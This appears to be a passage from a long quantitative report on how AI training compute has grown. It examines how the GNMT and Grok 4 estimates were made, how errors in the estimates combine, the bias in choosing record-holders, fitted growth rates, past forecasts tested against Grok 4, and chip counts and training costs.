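The 2026 figure is almost certainly too low, because nobody has published an estimate for a 2026 model. If the trend from Grok 4 continues, the largest model at the end of 2026 will use 3.6e27 to 4.9e27 FLOP, which is 550,000 to 740,000 times as much as GNMT.

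### Where GNMT's figure comes from

GNMT is the largest 2016 system in Epoch AI's table, so every comparison with that year's record depends on it. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe a much smaller training run. They trained an English-to-French model on a public dataset of 36 million sentence pairs, which took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs. With OpenAI's figures of 8.5e12 FLOP/s for the K80's peak speed and 33% for utilization, the hardware formula gives:

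96 × 6 × 86,400 × 8.5e12 × 0.33 ≈ 1.4e20 FLOP

OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a later list of the compute different networks needed to reach the same performance, has the same figure for GNMT. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6e21 is 47 times higher.

The higher figure almost certainly comes from OpenAI's 2018 survey, which tried to estimate the training compute of the model that Google used in its translation service. OpenAI added the three days of reinforcement learning that Wu and colleagues had used to refine the English-to-French model, then multiplied the result by about 32 to allow for the larger production dataset.

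Google's production datasets were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones. OpenAI assumed that Google went through this data once, instead of ten times as with the public data, so production training would take 10 to 100 times as much computation. It then took the geometric midpoint, √(10 × 100), or 31.6:

96 × 9 × 86,400 × 8.5e12 × 0.33 × 31.6 ≈ 6.6e21 FLOP

OpenAI printed the result as 6.9e21 FLOP, but its inputs multiply to 6.6e21, which is Epoch AI's figure. For Xception, a Google image network, OpenAI printed 4.5e20, but its inputs multiply to 4.4e20, which is also Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI seems to have redone the multiplication with OpenAI's inputs.

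Wu and colleagues say that they trained the production models for more steps, which supports a multiplier above one but not any particular value. The same 96 GPUs would have needed about 285 days to perform 6.6e21 FLOP at the same speed, but Google could have used more GPUs, so the figure is still possible. It is also doubtful that the production models had the three days of reinforcement learning, since human raters saw almost no improvement from it and Google had little reason to use it. Without it, OpenAI's calculation gives 4.4e21 FLOP.

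OpenAI used only the hardware method for GNMT, but Wu and colleagues describe the network in enough detail to count operations too. GNMT consists mostly of LSTM layers, which are recurrent. Epoch AI's formula for an LSTM layer with N inputs and M outputs is 8 × (N + M) × M FLOP per token, or 17 million for a layer with 1,024 of each. GNMT has nine such layers to process the source sentence, one with more inputs, and eight wider ones to generate the translation. With an output layer for 32,000 possible tokens, the forward pass takes about 4.3e8 FLOP for each source token and its counterpart in the translation. Multiplying by 3.5 for a recurrent network, and assuming 30 tokens per sentence, gives 4.5e10 FLOP per sentence pair.

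One pass through 3.6 to 36 billion production sentence pairs would then take 1.6e20 to 1.6e21 FLOP, which is 4 to 40 times less than Epoch AI's figure. A larger production model or several passes through the data would close the gap.

The same count helps to explain the difference. On the public dataset, Wu and colleagues made 2 million updates with 128 sentence pairs each, or about seven passes through the data and 1.1e19 FLOP. That is less than 3% of what the chips could have done at full speed, far below OpenAI's assumption of 33%. But 12 copies of the model trained at once, and if each copy made 2 million updates, the total would be 1.4e20 FLOP, matching the hardware estimate. The model would then have gone through the public data about 85 times, not ten, and OpenAI's multiplier for the production data would be much too high. Either way, the production estimate should probably come down.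 However, OpenAI confirmed most of its calculations with the original researchers, so the single pass may have been more than a guess.

| What the GNMT figure covers | FLOP | Grok 4 ÷ GNMT |
|---|---|---|
| Six-day run on public data | 1.4e20 | 3.6 million |
| The same run with reinforcement learning | 2.1e20 | 2.4 million |
| One pass through production data, by counting | 1.6e20 to 1.6e21 | 310,000 to 3.1 million |
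| Production model, OpenAI's lowest multiplier | 2.1e21 | 240,000 |
| Production model, OpenAI's midpoint | 6.6e21 | 76,000 |
| Production model, OpenAI's highest multiplier | 2.1e22 | 24,000 |

An error in GNMT's figure affects the 2016 record less than this table suggests. If GNMT used only 1.4e20 FLOP, the largest system of 2016 would be Google Brain's search over 12,800 image networks, at 2.2e21 FLOP, and the ratio would be 230,000. Excluding the search's unsuccessful candidates would make AlphaGo Lee the largest, for a ratio of 260,000. As long as AlphaGo Lee's figure is roughly right, Grok 4 used at most about 260,000 times as much compute as the largest system of 2016.

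### One network or several

Some estimates for older systems are much more reliable. OpenAI calculated compute for AlexNet, Seq2Seq, VGG, the speech-recognition system DeepSpeech2 and Google Brain's network search in two ways, by counting operations and from the chips used and the training time. The two results for each system differed by 6% to 47%. All five papers gave enough detail that OpenAI had to make only small assumptions.

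Even when the two methods agree, estimates for the same system can differ in what they cover. For Seq2Seq, OpenAI got 7.3e18 FLOP by counting and 8.1e18 from the hardware, while Epoch AI lists 5.6e19, nearly eight times the count. Epoch AI's figure is probably higher because it covers the ensemble that gave Google its best results, a group of separately trained networks that produce a translation together. OpenAI deliberately ignored ensembles in 2018, but its later list includes the Seq2Seq ensemble at 4.0e19 FLOP, about five times its hardware estimate for one network.

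Grok 4 used 68 million times as much compute as a single Seq2Seq network, 12 million times OpenAI's estimate for the ensemble and 9 million times the amount in Epoch AI's entry. The ensemble is the fairer choice for a comparison with Google's best translation result of 2014, because Google had to train every network in it. The single-network figure is the right one for comparing the compute that went into one network. The VGG and AlexNet estimates cover one network each, so a table that mixes them with the Seq2Seq ensemble isn't fully consistent.

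### How errors combine

Epoch AI gives each system one of three confidence labels. Each label describes a 90% interval, meaning that the true value should lie inside it nine times out of ten.

- Confident: within a factor of 3, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude either way.
- Likely: within a factor of 10, or 1 order of magnitude.
- Speculative: within a factor of 31, or 1.5 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI labels an estimate Confident if the developer reported the figure or if the only assumption is a typical utilization. It may label an estimate Likely if the number format is ambiguous, and it uses Speculative for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported details. The label reflects the least certain of three figures, which are the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the compute, so the compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests. OpenAI's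 multiplier for GNMT has a tenfold range even without any uncertainty about the chips or the number of passes, so the estimate is Likely at best by these criteria.

A ratio combines the errors of both estimates. In the worst case they multiply, so a figure good to a factor of 3 and another good to a factor of 10 could make the ratio wrong by a factor of 30. But this happens only if one estimate is far too high and the other far too low. If the errors are independent, and roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the widths of the intervals combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

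width for the ratio = √(width for the newer system² + width for the older system²)

Widths of 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude combine to √(0.25 + 1), or 1.12 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 13. For example, if Grok 4's estimate is Confident and SNM-skip's is Likely, the ratio of 1.7 million has a 90% interval of roughly 130,000 to 22 million.

The yearly growth factor looks much more certain than the ten-year ratio because it is the tenth root of that ratio. An uncertainty of 1.12 orders of magnitude in the ratio becomes 0.11 orders of magnitude in the yearly factor, or a factor of 1.3. The estimated growth from SNM-skip to Grok 4 is 3.9 times a year, with an interval of about 3.0 to 4.9.

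| Labels of the two estimates | Error in the ratio | Error in the yearly factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and Confident | 5 times | 1.2 times |
| Confident and Likely | 13 times | 1.3 times |
| Likely and Likely | 26 times | 1.4 times |
| Confident and Speculative | 38 times | 1.4 times |
| Likely and Speculative | 63 times | 1.5 times |
| Speculative and Speculative | 130 times | 1.6 times |

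An error of a factor of 1.3 per year in the last column compounds to a factor of about 13 over ten years, so the yearly factor doesn't measure the total increase any more precisely. Most of the error in the ratio comes from the less certain of the two estimates. If xAI published Grok 4's exact training compute, the error in the ratio to a Likely system would only fall from a factor of 13 to a factor of 10, so better information about the older system would help more.

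It is reasonable to assume the errors are independent when the two estimates use different methods and sources, as estimates for systems ten years apart often do. The assumption fails if both estimates contain the same mistake. For example, if an estimator assumes 33% utilization for both systems but both reached 25%, the two estimates are too high by the same factor and the ratio is still correct. With shared errors like this, an interval that assumes independence is too wide. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions, the interval is too narrow, and the factor of 13 could rise to as much as 32.

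The intervals also don't cover mistakes about what to count. The 500-fold gap for AlphaGo Zero, for example, is far outside even the Speculative range.

### Why the largest estimate is often too large

Choosing the largest system introduces a bias even if every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose ten systems all used exactly 1e20 FLOP, and an estimator knows each figure to within a factor of 10. The largest estimate will nearly always be too high. With independent, bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, it would typically be almost nine times the true value. If the estimates were good to within a factor of 3, it would still typically be nearly three times the true value.

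Epoch AI says it assumes its estimates are unbiased. This may be true of the database as a whole, but the record-holder's estimate can still be biased. The bias is worst when several systems have similar estimates and large errors. If one system really used far more compute than the others, it will probably have the largest estimate whatever the errors, and the bias nearly disappears.

SNM-skip's compute estimate is more than five times the next largest for 2015. The gap could mean that SNM-skip really was exceptional or that its estimate is too high. If the estimate is too high, Grok 4's ratio to the true record is above 1.7 million. Removing SNM-skip would make Seq2Seq the record-holder and raise the ratio to 9 million. GNMT's lead is smaller, at three times the runner-up, but its estimate includes a large guess and so is likely too high.

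The newer system's estimate has the same problem, but there the bias raises the ratio. Grok 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are within a factor of 2.4 of each other in the table, which is less than the error Epoch AI allows for a Confident estimate. *Compute-intensive models* put Grok 3 at 4.64e26 FLOP, within 8% of Grok 4. Overestimates of the newer and older records partly cancel in the division, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. Averaging the top five systems on each side reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because an overestimated system is still more likely to make the top five.

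### Models without an estimate

Missing models bias the record in the opposite direction. A system can only hold the record in Epoch AI's table if somebody has estimated its compute, so apart from errors in the estimates, the true frontier can be higher than the table suggests but not lower. For its analysis of notable models since 2010, Epoch AI dropped every model without a compute figure or a publication date and kept 428. Leaving out small models doesn't affect the record, but some of the missing models may be large, because the companies with the most chips also have the strongest reasons to keep their training details secret.

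Epoch AI fills some of the gaps with estimates based on benchmark scores. These estimates are less certain, so including them when choosing the largest figure makes it more likely that the record is too high.

Missing models can make the ratio too high or too low. In 2016, companies were already running systems trained with more compute than the experiments they described in detail, such as Google's production translation models. If Google or another company had a larger system that it did not disclose, the older record is too low and the ratio too high. Secrecy is a much bigger problem for recent systems, so the 2025 record is more likely than the 2015 record to be missing a larger model, and the 2026 record is almost certainly missing one.

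The missing models probably make a ratio between published records too low when the newer system is from 2025 or later. The bias from choosing the largest estimate could raise or lower the ratio. When SNM-skip is the older system, an inflated estimate of its compute would lower the ratio further, so 1.7 million is more likely to understate than overstate how much the largest training runs grew between July 2015 and July 2025.

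## Fitting a growth rate to many systems

Doubling the estimate of Grok 4's compute doubles every ratio calculated from it, but it changes a trend line fitted to hundreds of systems much less. Given the release dates in Epoch AI's table, the ten-year increase implied by the line would rise by less than 1%.

The fitted line describes the average growth of a group of systems. The result depends on which systems and years the analyst includes, and on whether the fit allows the growth rate to change over time.

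### How the regression works

The usual method is a log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute:

log₁₀C = a + b × t

Here C is a system's training compute, t is its release date in years, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in orders of magnitude per year. The regression finds the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the systems and the line. Compute then grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. The slope is:

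b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

where y is log₁₀C, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the systems. Systems released long before or after the average date affect the slope most, because t − t̄ is largest for them.

Epoch AI's current fit covers 428 notable models released since 2010. Its slope is 0.67 orders of magnitude a year, which means compute grows 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The headline on the page reporting the fit gives 4.4 times a year without explaining the difference, so one of the two figures is probably out of date. Over ten years, compute would grow about 2.7 million times at the lower rate and 5.3 million times at the higher rate.

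The fit has an R² of 0.60, so release dates account for 60% of the variation in log₁₀C. The rest is scatter around the line, and systems released at nearly the same time can differ enormously in compute. In August 2023, Carnegie Mellon University released PeptideBERT, a biology model that took 4.9e16 FLOP. Nine days later, the Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B, a language model that took 78 million times as much. That ratio is far larger than the one between Grok 4 and the largest system of ten years earlier.

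In its 2024 analysis of compute trends, Epoch AI measured how widely notable models scatter around the line by fitting it to nine tenths of them, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. The mean squared error was 3.27. Its square root is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the line typically missed a model's compute by a factor of about 64, which makes it almost useless for estimating the compute of a single model.

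The slope is still fairly precise because models above and below the line largely cancel out. If the scatter is random, quadrupling the number of models halves the error in the slope. But some of the 428 models are closely related. The table lists three versions of Nvidia's NVLM at 3.0e24 FLOP each, and PaLM and two models built on it at 2.5e24 each. The interval should therefore probably be wider than 4.3 to 5.2.

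### Small models that are not yet notable

The notability criteria may also make the line too steep. Small models often qualify through their citations, which take years to accumulate, while a large commercial model can qualify at once through wide use. In Epoch AI's table, 24 of the 64 models from 2023 took less than 1e22 FLOP to train, but only 4 of the 54 from 2024 did. Researchers can't have given up small models that abruptly, so many small models from 2024 had probably not yet met the criteria when Epoch AI compiled the table.

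Leaving out small models at the end of the period raises that end of the fitted line. This could partly explain why Epoch AI's estimate for notable models rose from 4.1 times a year, with data to May 2024, to 4.7 times a year, with data to September 2025.

The effect is much stronger over short periods. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition, compares the median training compute of notable models in successive years. The median rose from 6.33e22 FLOP in 2023 to 3.03e24 in 2024, a factor of 48, and then to 4.08e24 in 2025, a factor of 1.35. The paper attributes the jump in 2024 to the arrival of large language models, and compares the factor of 1.35 with other growth rates. Neither factor is a sensible estimate of the trend, because the mix of models changed so much between 2023 and 2024.

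Even a regression gives an imprecise growth rate when the data cover a short period. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Over ten years, the lowest rate in that interval would produce a 58-fold increase and the highest a 52-billion-fold increase.

### The published rates over ten years

Epoch AI has published growth rates for several groups of systems. For most of them, it calculated the interval with a bootstrap. It drew a random sample of the models, allowing repeats, then refitted the line, and did this 1,000 times. The last column below shows each central rate raised to the tenth power.

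| Systems | Period | Growth per year, with interval | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7–4.6) | 1.3 million |
| Notable models | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7 times (4.3–5.2) | 5.3 million |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9–5.7) | 17 million |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) | 1.7 million |
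| Frontier models, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times (2.8–4.1) | 150,000 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times (7.4–12.2) | 6 billion |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times (3.1–7.3) | 10 million |
| Frontier language models, current estimate | Since 2020 | 5 times (4–6) | 10 million |

Growth of 5.3 times a year is 1.6 times as fast as growth of 3.3 times a year, but over ten years it produces an increase 114 times as large. Even a single estimate can leave a wide range. Epoch AI's interval for frontier language models, 4 to 6 times a year, gives ten-year increases of 1 million to 60 million times.

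Some of the intervals described as 90% intervals may be 80% intervals. Epoch AI describes the range of 3.1 to 7.3 for the largest language models as a 90% interval in its text but as an 80% interval in its summary table.

Growth of 4.2 times a year for ten years multiplies compute by 1.7 million, which matches the ratio of Grok 4's compute to SNM-skip's. The match is partly luck, because the rate describes 2018 to 2024 and the ratio covers 2015 to 2025. Still, the ratio doesn't require unusually fast or slow growth.

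### Who belongs to the frontier

The estimated growth rate depends little on the choice to use the ten largest models. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and the rate stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

Changing the type of definition affects the estimated growth rate much more. In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers defined large-scale models as those at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their time, on a logarithmic scale. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year, compared with 5.3 under the top-ten rule. Over ten years, the increase is 480,000-fold instead of 17-million-fold. Epoch AI prefers the top-ten rule because outliers and small models affect it less and the resulting list better matches Epoch AI's idea of the frontier.

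If Epoch AI ranked only systems from 2010 onwards, the top-ten rule counted the first ten as frontier models regardless of size, including the small Montreal network from May 2010. Counting such small systems would lower the start of the fitted line and exaggerate the early growth.

The start date also affects the rate for language models. Epoch AI started that trend in June 2017, when Google introduced the Transformer, because it had data on only 21 earlier language models. It suggests that language models' compute then grew so quickly because they began well below the frontier and caught up with it around 2020. But starting in 2017 leaves out GNMT, a language model that held the compute record in 2016 and used about 900 times as much as the Transformer. The 9.5-fold rate describes how Transformers caught up, so extending it over a decade would be a mistake.

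The rates for individual companies are less certain because each has released fewer large models. Epoch AI found growth of 5.3 times a year for OpenAI (2.5–10.2), 4.9 for Google DeepMind (3.8–6.1) and 7.1 for Meta (4.8–10.1). The rate for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone was 10.9, but the interval was wide (4.0–62.6) because there were only five models.

An analyst can also choose the systems by hand. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve "representative" models, from AlexNet to estimated frontier runs of 2026, and gets a growth rate of 3.5 times a year. A line through only AlexNet and the 2026 runs would give over four times a year, so the ten models in between must have lowered the slope, and a different ten could have raised it.

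### Did growth slow down around 2018?

A straight line assumes that the growth rate never changed. Epoch AI compared it with three alternatives: a line with one change of slope, a line that can also jump at the break, and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. It scored each fit with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures the size of the errors and adds a penalty for every extra adjustable number. Lower scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable. The figures in brackets are yearly growth, measured after the break if there is one.

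| Systems | Straight line | Change of slope | Jump and change of slope | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 1,352 (4.1) | 1,358 (5.6) | 1,361 (4.6) | 1,355 |
| Frontier models, with the AlphaGo systems | 239 (5.3) | 201 (3.3) | 195 (4.4) | 276 |
| Frontier models, without them | 222 (5.3) | 202 (4.2) | 203 (4.8) | 262 |
| Ten largest language models | 151 (10.0) | 136 (5.0) | 136 (6.7) | 170 |

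For notable models, a straight line scored best, but a line with a change of slope did better in 42% of the bootstrap samples, so Epoch AI couldn't rule out that growth had accelerated. For frontier models, a line with a change of slope did better in every sample, and the fitted change was in 2018. Without the AlphaGo systems, the interval for that date runs from October 2016 to August 2019.

The break improves predictions much less than you would expect from the BIC scores. Epoch AI tested both lines on frontier models it had left out of the fit, again excluding the AlphaGo systems. The straight line was typically off by a factor of 5.3, and the line with a break by a factor of 5.2. Either line is adequate for describing past systems, but in a ten-year projection, using a growth rate of 5.3 times a year instead of 4.2 changes the result by a factor of ten.

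The two excluded outliers are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, Go programs from 2017 that used most of their compute to simulate games. Epoch AI says that including them reduces recent growth to 3.3 times a year. That figure assumes the two parts of the line must meet at the break, so two very large systems just before 2018 raise the meeting point and flatten the line after it. If the line can jump at the break, recent growth is 4.4 times a year even with both systems included, and this version fits better by Epoch AI's scores.

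Epoch AI has since lowered its figures for both systems, and the new figures seem to cover only the network updates. The systems would now rank fifth and tenth among those released by then, at 6.5e20 and 3.4e20 FLOP. They are no longer outliers, so including them in a new fit should make little difference. Counting the compute used for self-play games would make them outliers again.

The current table still shows a slow period without them. The record rose only 3.3-fold in three years, from 6.6e21 FLOP for GNMT in September 2016 to 2.2e22 for Nvidia's Megatron-BERT in September 2019. GNMT's figure is probably too high, but the rise from the next-largest system of 2016, Google Brain's network search, was still only tenfold in just under three years.

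Epoch AI's tentative explanation is a "compute overhang". Before 2018, most experiments used far less hardware than was available, so researchers could scale up quickly by adding GPUs to small clusters. Going beyond about 1e22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. The records of 2016 to 2019 fit this explanation because they stayed close to 1e22 FLOP for three years, but they are too few to confirm it.

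*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), an issue brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also studied Epoch AI's data. According to Epoch AI, it found a slowdown after about 2017, using only models that came within 10% of the previous record. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* says that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Later models don't support that, since the compute record grew tenfold from Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, or 4.3 times a year.

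### The three eras

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of machine learning into three eras, using about 120 systems released since 1952. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to the pace of Moore's Law, and every 5.6 months from then on, which is growth of 4.4 times a year. In a 2019 addendum to its survey, OpenAI had found a similar doubling time for the earlier period, about two years from 1959 to 2012.

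Sevilla and colleagues date the start of their third era to late 2015, when large companies began training systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as expected from the existing trend. They fitted a separate line to 16 of these large-scale systems and found that training compute doubled only every 9.9 months (95% interval: 7.7 to 17.1 months), which means it grew by a factor of 2.3 a year.

The split between regular and large-scale systems was partly a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations to match. When they tested lower thresholds, the doubling time rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the exact threshold wasn't critical. They also listed reasons why the slower growth might be real, including the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, large models that companies hadn't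 disclosed, and the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, although the shortage came too late to explain a break in 2018.

In their data, splitting the trend at an unusual moment gives a faster growth rate for each part than for the whole period. Compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months from then until early 2022, but only every 5.7 months over the whole period. This is possible because the two fitted lines don't meet. The earlier one ends at 1e21 FLOP, after the AlphaGo systems, and the later one starts at 5e19.

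### Testing the trends as forecasts

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months described its own period well, since Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months for nearly the same years with twice as many systems. But growth soon fell behind it. Extended from AlexNet to the release of GPT-3 in May 2020, the trend gives 6.5e25 FLOP, about 200 times what GPT-3 used. From AlexNet to Grok 4 is 153 months, or 45 doublings:

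4.7e17 × 2⁴⁵ ≈ 1.7e31 FLOP

That is about 35,000 times Grok 4's compute. The trend would have reached Grok 4's level in early 2021. OpenAI had suggested only that the growth could continue for "several more years", and expected cost to limit it eventually. In 2022, CSET wrote that such growth clearly couldn't last long and might already have begun to slow, and it was right about the 2018 rate.

Alex Lyzhov had gone further in 2021 and argued that growth had stalled soon after OpenAI published its survey. By his count, GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have doubled nine times in that period. Sevilla and colleagues summarise his result as a doubling time of more than two years.

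Lyzhov's conclusion depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero. With Epoch AI's current, lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute, which is a doubling every 3.5 months and almost exactly OpenAI's trend. Compute for the self-play games should be counted, so Lyzhov was right that the largest known run had barely grown. But that slow growth did not continue. If compute had doubled every two years from GPT-3 onward, it would have reached 1.8e24 FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 270 times that.

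The large-scale trend that Sevilla and colleagues found was also too slow. Their line reached 8e23 FLOP in early 2022. Extending it 41 months at a doubling time of 9.9 months gives 1.4e25 FLOP, about 1/35 of what Grok 4 used. Part of the gap arises because the line runs through the middle of the large systems and Grok 4 was a record. Starting from the largest system of early 2022, Google's FLAN at 2.0e24 FLOP, reduces the gap to a factor of 14.

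The trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all systems forecast the frontier much better than their trend for large systems. It stood at 6e22 FLOP in early 2022, and doubling every 5.6 months takes it to 9.6e24 by July 2025. That is less than two and a half times the 2025 median in *AI Sovereignty*, which is 4.1e24. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slower growth of the large systems might be noise.

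Epoch AI tested its growth rate of four to five times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of four times a year gives about 1e25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of five times gives 3e25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2e25. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, the two rates give 4e25 and 8e25, compared with an estimate of 5e25.

This isn't a true forecast, because Epoch AI had fitted the rates to data that included both models. It repeated the exercise using only systems released by June 2020. Compute had grown 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. These rates give a range of 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP for GPT-4, which includes the estimate but is too wide to be very useful.

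Grok 4 is a fairer test of the 2024 rates because xAI released it more than a year after the data ended. The table compares each trend's prediction for July 2025 with Grok 4's 5.0e26 FLOP.

| Trend | Starting point | FLOP in July 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: doubling every 3.4 months | AlexNet | 1.7e31 | 35,000 times too high |
| Lyzhov, 2021: doubling every two years | GPT-3 | 1.8e24 | 270 times too low |
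| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022: large-scale systems, doubling every 9.9 months | Fitted line | 1.4e25 | 35 times too low |
| Frontier models to June 2020: 6.9 times a year | GPT-3 | 6.1e27 | 12 times too high |
| Notable models to June 2020: 3.2 times a year | GPT-3 | 1.2e26 | 4.2 times too low |
| Epoch AI, 2024: 4 times a year | GPT-3 | 3.7e26 | 1.3 times too low |
| Epoch AI, 2024: 5 times a year | GPT-3 | 1.2e27 | 2.3 times too high |

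Epoch AI's range was the most accurate, but it was also the easiest to get right, because its data ended only 14 months before Grok 4. The other trends were extended three to seven years past the end of their data. The least accurate forecasts came from OpenAI's survey and Lyzhov's update, and both depended heavily on AlphaGo Zero. Growth looked fast in OpenAI's survey because AlphaGo Zero was the largest system at the end of its data, and slow in Lyzhov's update because it used AlphaGo Zero as the starting point.

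Epoch AI used the data from the 2022 paper to make a longer forecast, whose outcome is not yet known. It assumed that compute would keep doubling about every six months for another 8 to 18 years and then slow to the pace of Moore's Law. Compute would therefore grow about fourfold a year until at least 2030, if chips, power and money allow it.

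## Checking the ratio against chips, training time and spending

A developer can raise training compute only by using more chips, using faster chips, running them for longer or using more of their capacity. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year, these inputs must have grown enough to supply it, and spending must have been high enough to pay for them.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

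Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each input, using models released from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest when they came out. It calculated the intervals from 500 bootstrap samples.

| Input | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 190 times |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 70 times |
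| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 31 times |

The three central rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, but Epoch AI measured 4.2 for training compute (3.7–4.6). Over ten years, the first rate gives 415,000-fold growth and the second gives 1.6-million-fold growth. The two figures differ because some developers disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse, so each of the three rates describes a slightly different group of models. For the models where all three inputs are known, Epoch AI multiplied the inputs before fitting the trend. The result was 4.3 times a year (3.6–4.9), and the difference from 4.2 was not statistically significant.

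Rising utilization could also have contributed to the growth in compute. It rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had a utilization figure. The split between the inputs is fairly stable, with the increase in the number of chips accounting for 40% of the growth among the ten largest models and 48% among the five largest.

This check is limited because Epoch AI estimates many models' compute by multiplying the number of chips, training time and chip speed. For those models, the two trends agree by construction, so the agreement is evidence only for models whose operations were counted separately.

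### Rebuilding a ratio from its parts

The same breakdown can be applied to two individual systems. Wu and colleagues trained the public version of GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, on 96 K80 chips for six days. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, those chips would have needed 102 days to perform the 3.5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates.

| | GNMT, September 2016 | Grok 3, February 2025 | Ratio | Growth per year |
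|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 96 | 100,000 | 1,040 | 2.3 times |
| Days | 6 | 102 | 17 | 1.4 times |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 8.5e12 (32-bit) | 989e12 (16-bit) | 116 | 1.8 times |
| Utilization | 33% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.0 times |
| Training compute | 1.4e20 | 3.5e26 | 2.5 million | 5.8 times |

The 102 days come from the compute estimate, so the table can't confirm that estimate. The construction dates are a better test. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus site to 2 September 2024, and Grok 3 came out the following February, less than 180 days later. Even a training run lasting that whole time would have used about 6e26 FLOP at 40% utilization. An estimate of 3.5e26 is well within that limit, but 1e27 would be hard to explain.

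The two systems are 8.4 years apart, and growth at the same rate for ten years would be about 40-million-fold. That is too high for the frontier, because 96 chips for six days was a small run even in 2016. With Epoch AI's figure of 6.6e21 FLOP for the version that Google put into service, the ratio falls to 53,000, or about 420,000 when scaled to ten years. Both calculations use the same chip speed, so they differ only in how many chips Google used and for how long.

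### Better chips and smaller numbers

Part of the 116-fold gain in speed comes from a change of number format. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed. Going from 32 bits to 16 therefore accounts for a factor of two, and better chips account for the remaining factor of 58. If xAI used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed again, the gain is 233-fold, the format accounts for a factor of four, and the run would have taken 51 days.

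Prices give a rough check on this split. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, list the K80 at $5,000 and 8e12 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers in 2014, and the A100 at $15,000 and 312e12 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers in 2020. Speed per dollar rose 13-fold in five and a half years. At the paper's long-run growth rate for 32-bit arithmetic alone, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, it would have risen sixfold. The remaining factor of 2.2 is close to the twofold gain expected from halving the number of bits.

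The gains were uneven. Using 16-bit numbers, the P100 of 2016 reached 19e12 FLOP/s and the V100 of 2018 reached 125e12, 6.6 times as many. Nvidia had added circuits specialised for the kind of multiplication that neural networks need. This jump probably explains why chip speed in Epoch AI's data grows 1.6 times a year when the fit starts in 2017, but only 1.4 times when it starts in 2018.

### What the runs cost

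Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of 41 frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. The cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

A developer still owns its chips when a run ends, so charging their full price to one model would exaggerate its cost. Cottier and colleagues charge only the value that the chips lose during the run, plus electricity. They assume that chips lose value at the rate at which newer ones improve:

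cost per chip ≈ value at the start × length of the run in years × 0.14 × ln 10

For GPT-4, the calculation starts with the $15,000 price of an A100 chip. The rest of the server multiplies that price by 1.66, and the network connecting the servers multiplies it by another 1.23, to about $30,600. 25,000 chips therefore cost $770 million. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so a 95-day run, the middle of Lee's range, would have started in May. By then each chip had lost value for about 1.75 years and was worth $17,400. It lost another $1,460 during the run, or $36 million for the whole cluster. Electricity brings the total close to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

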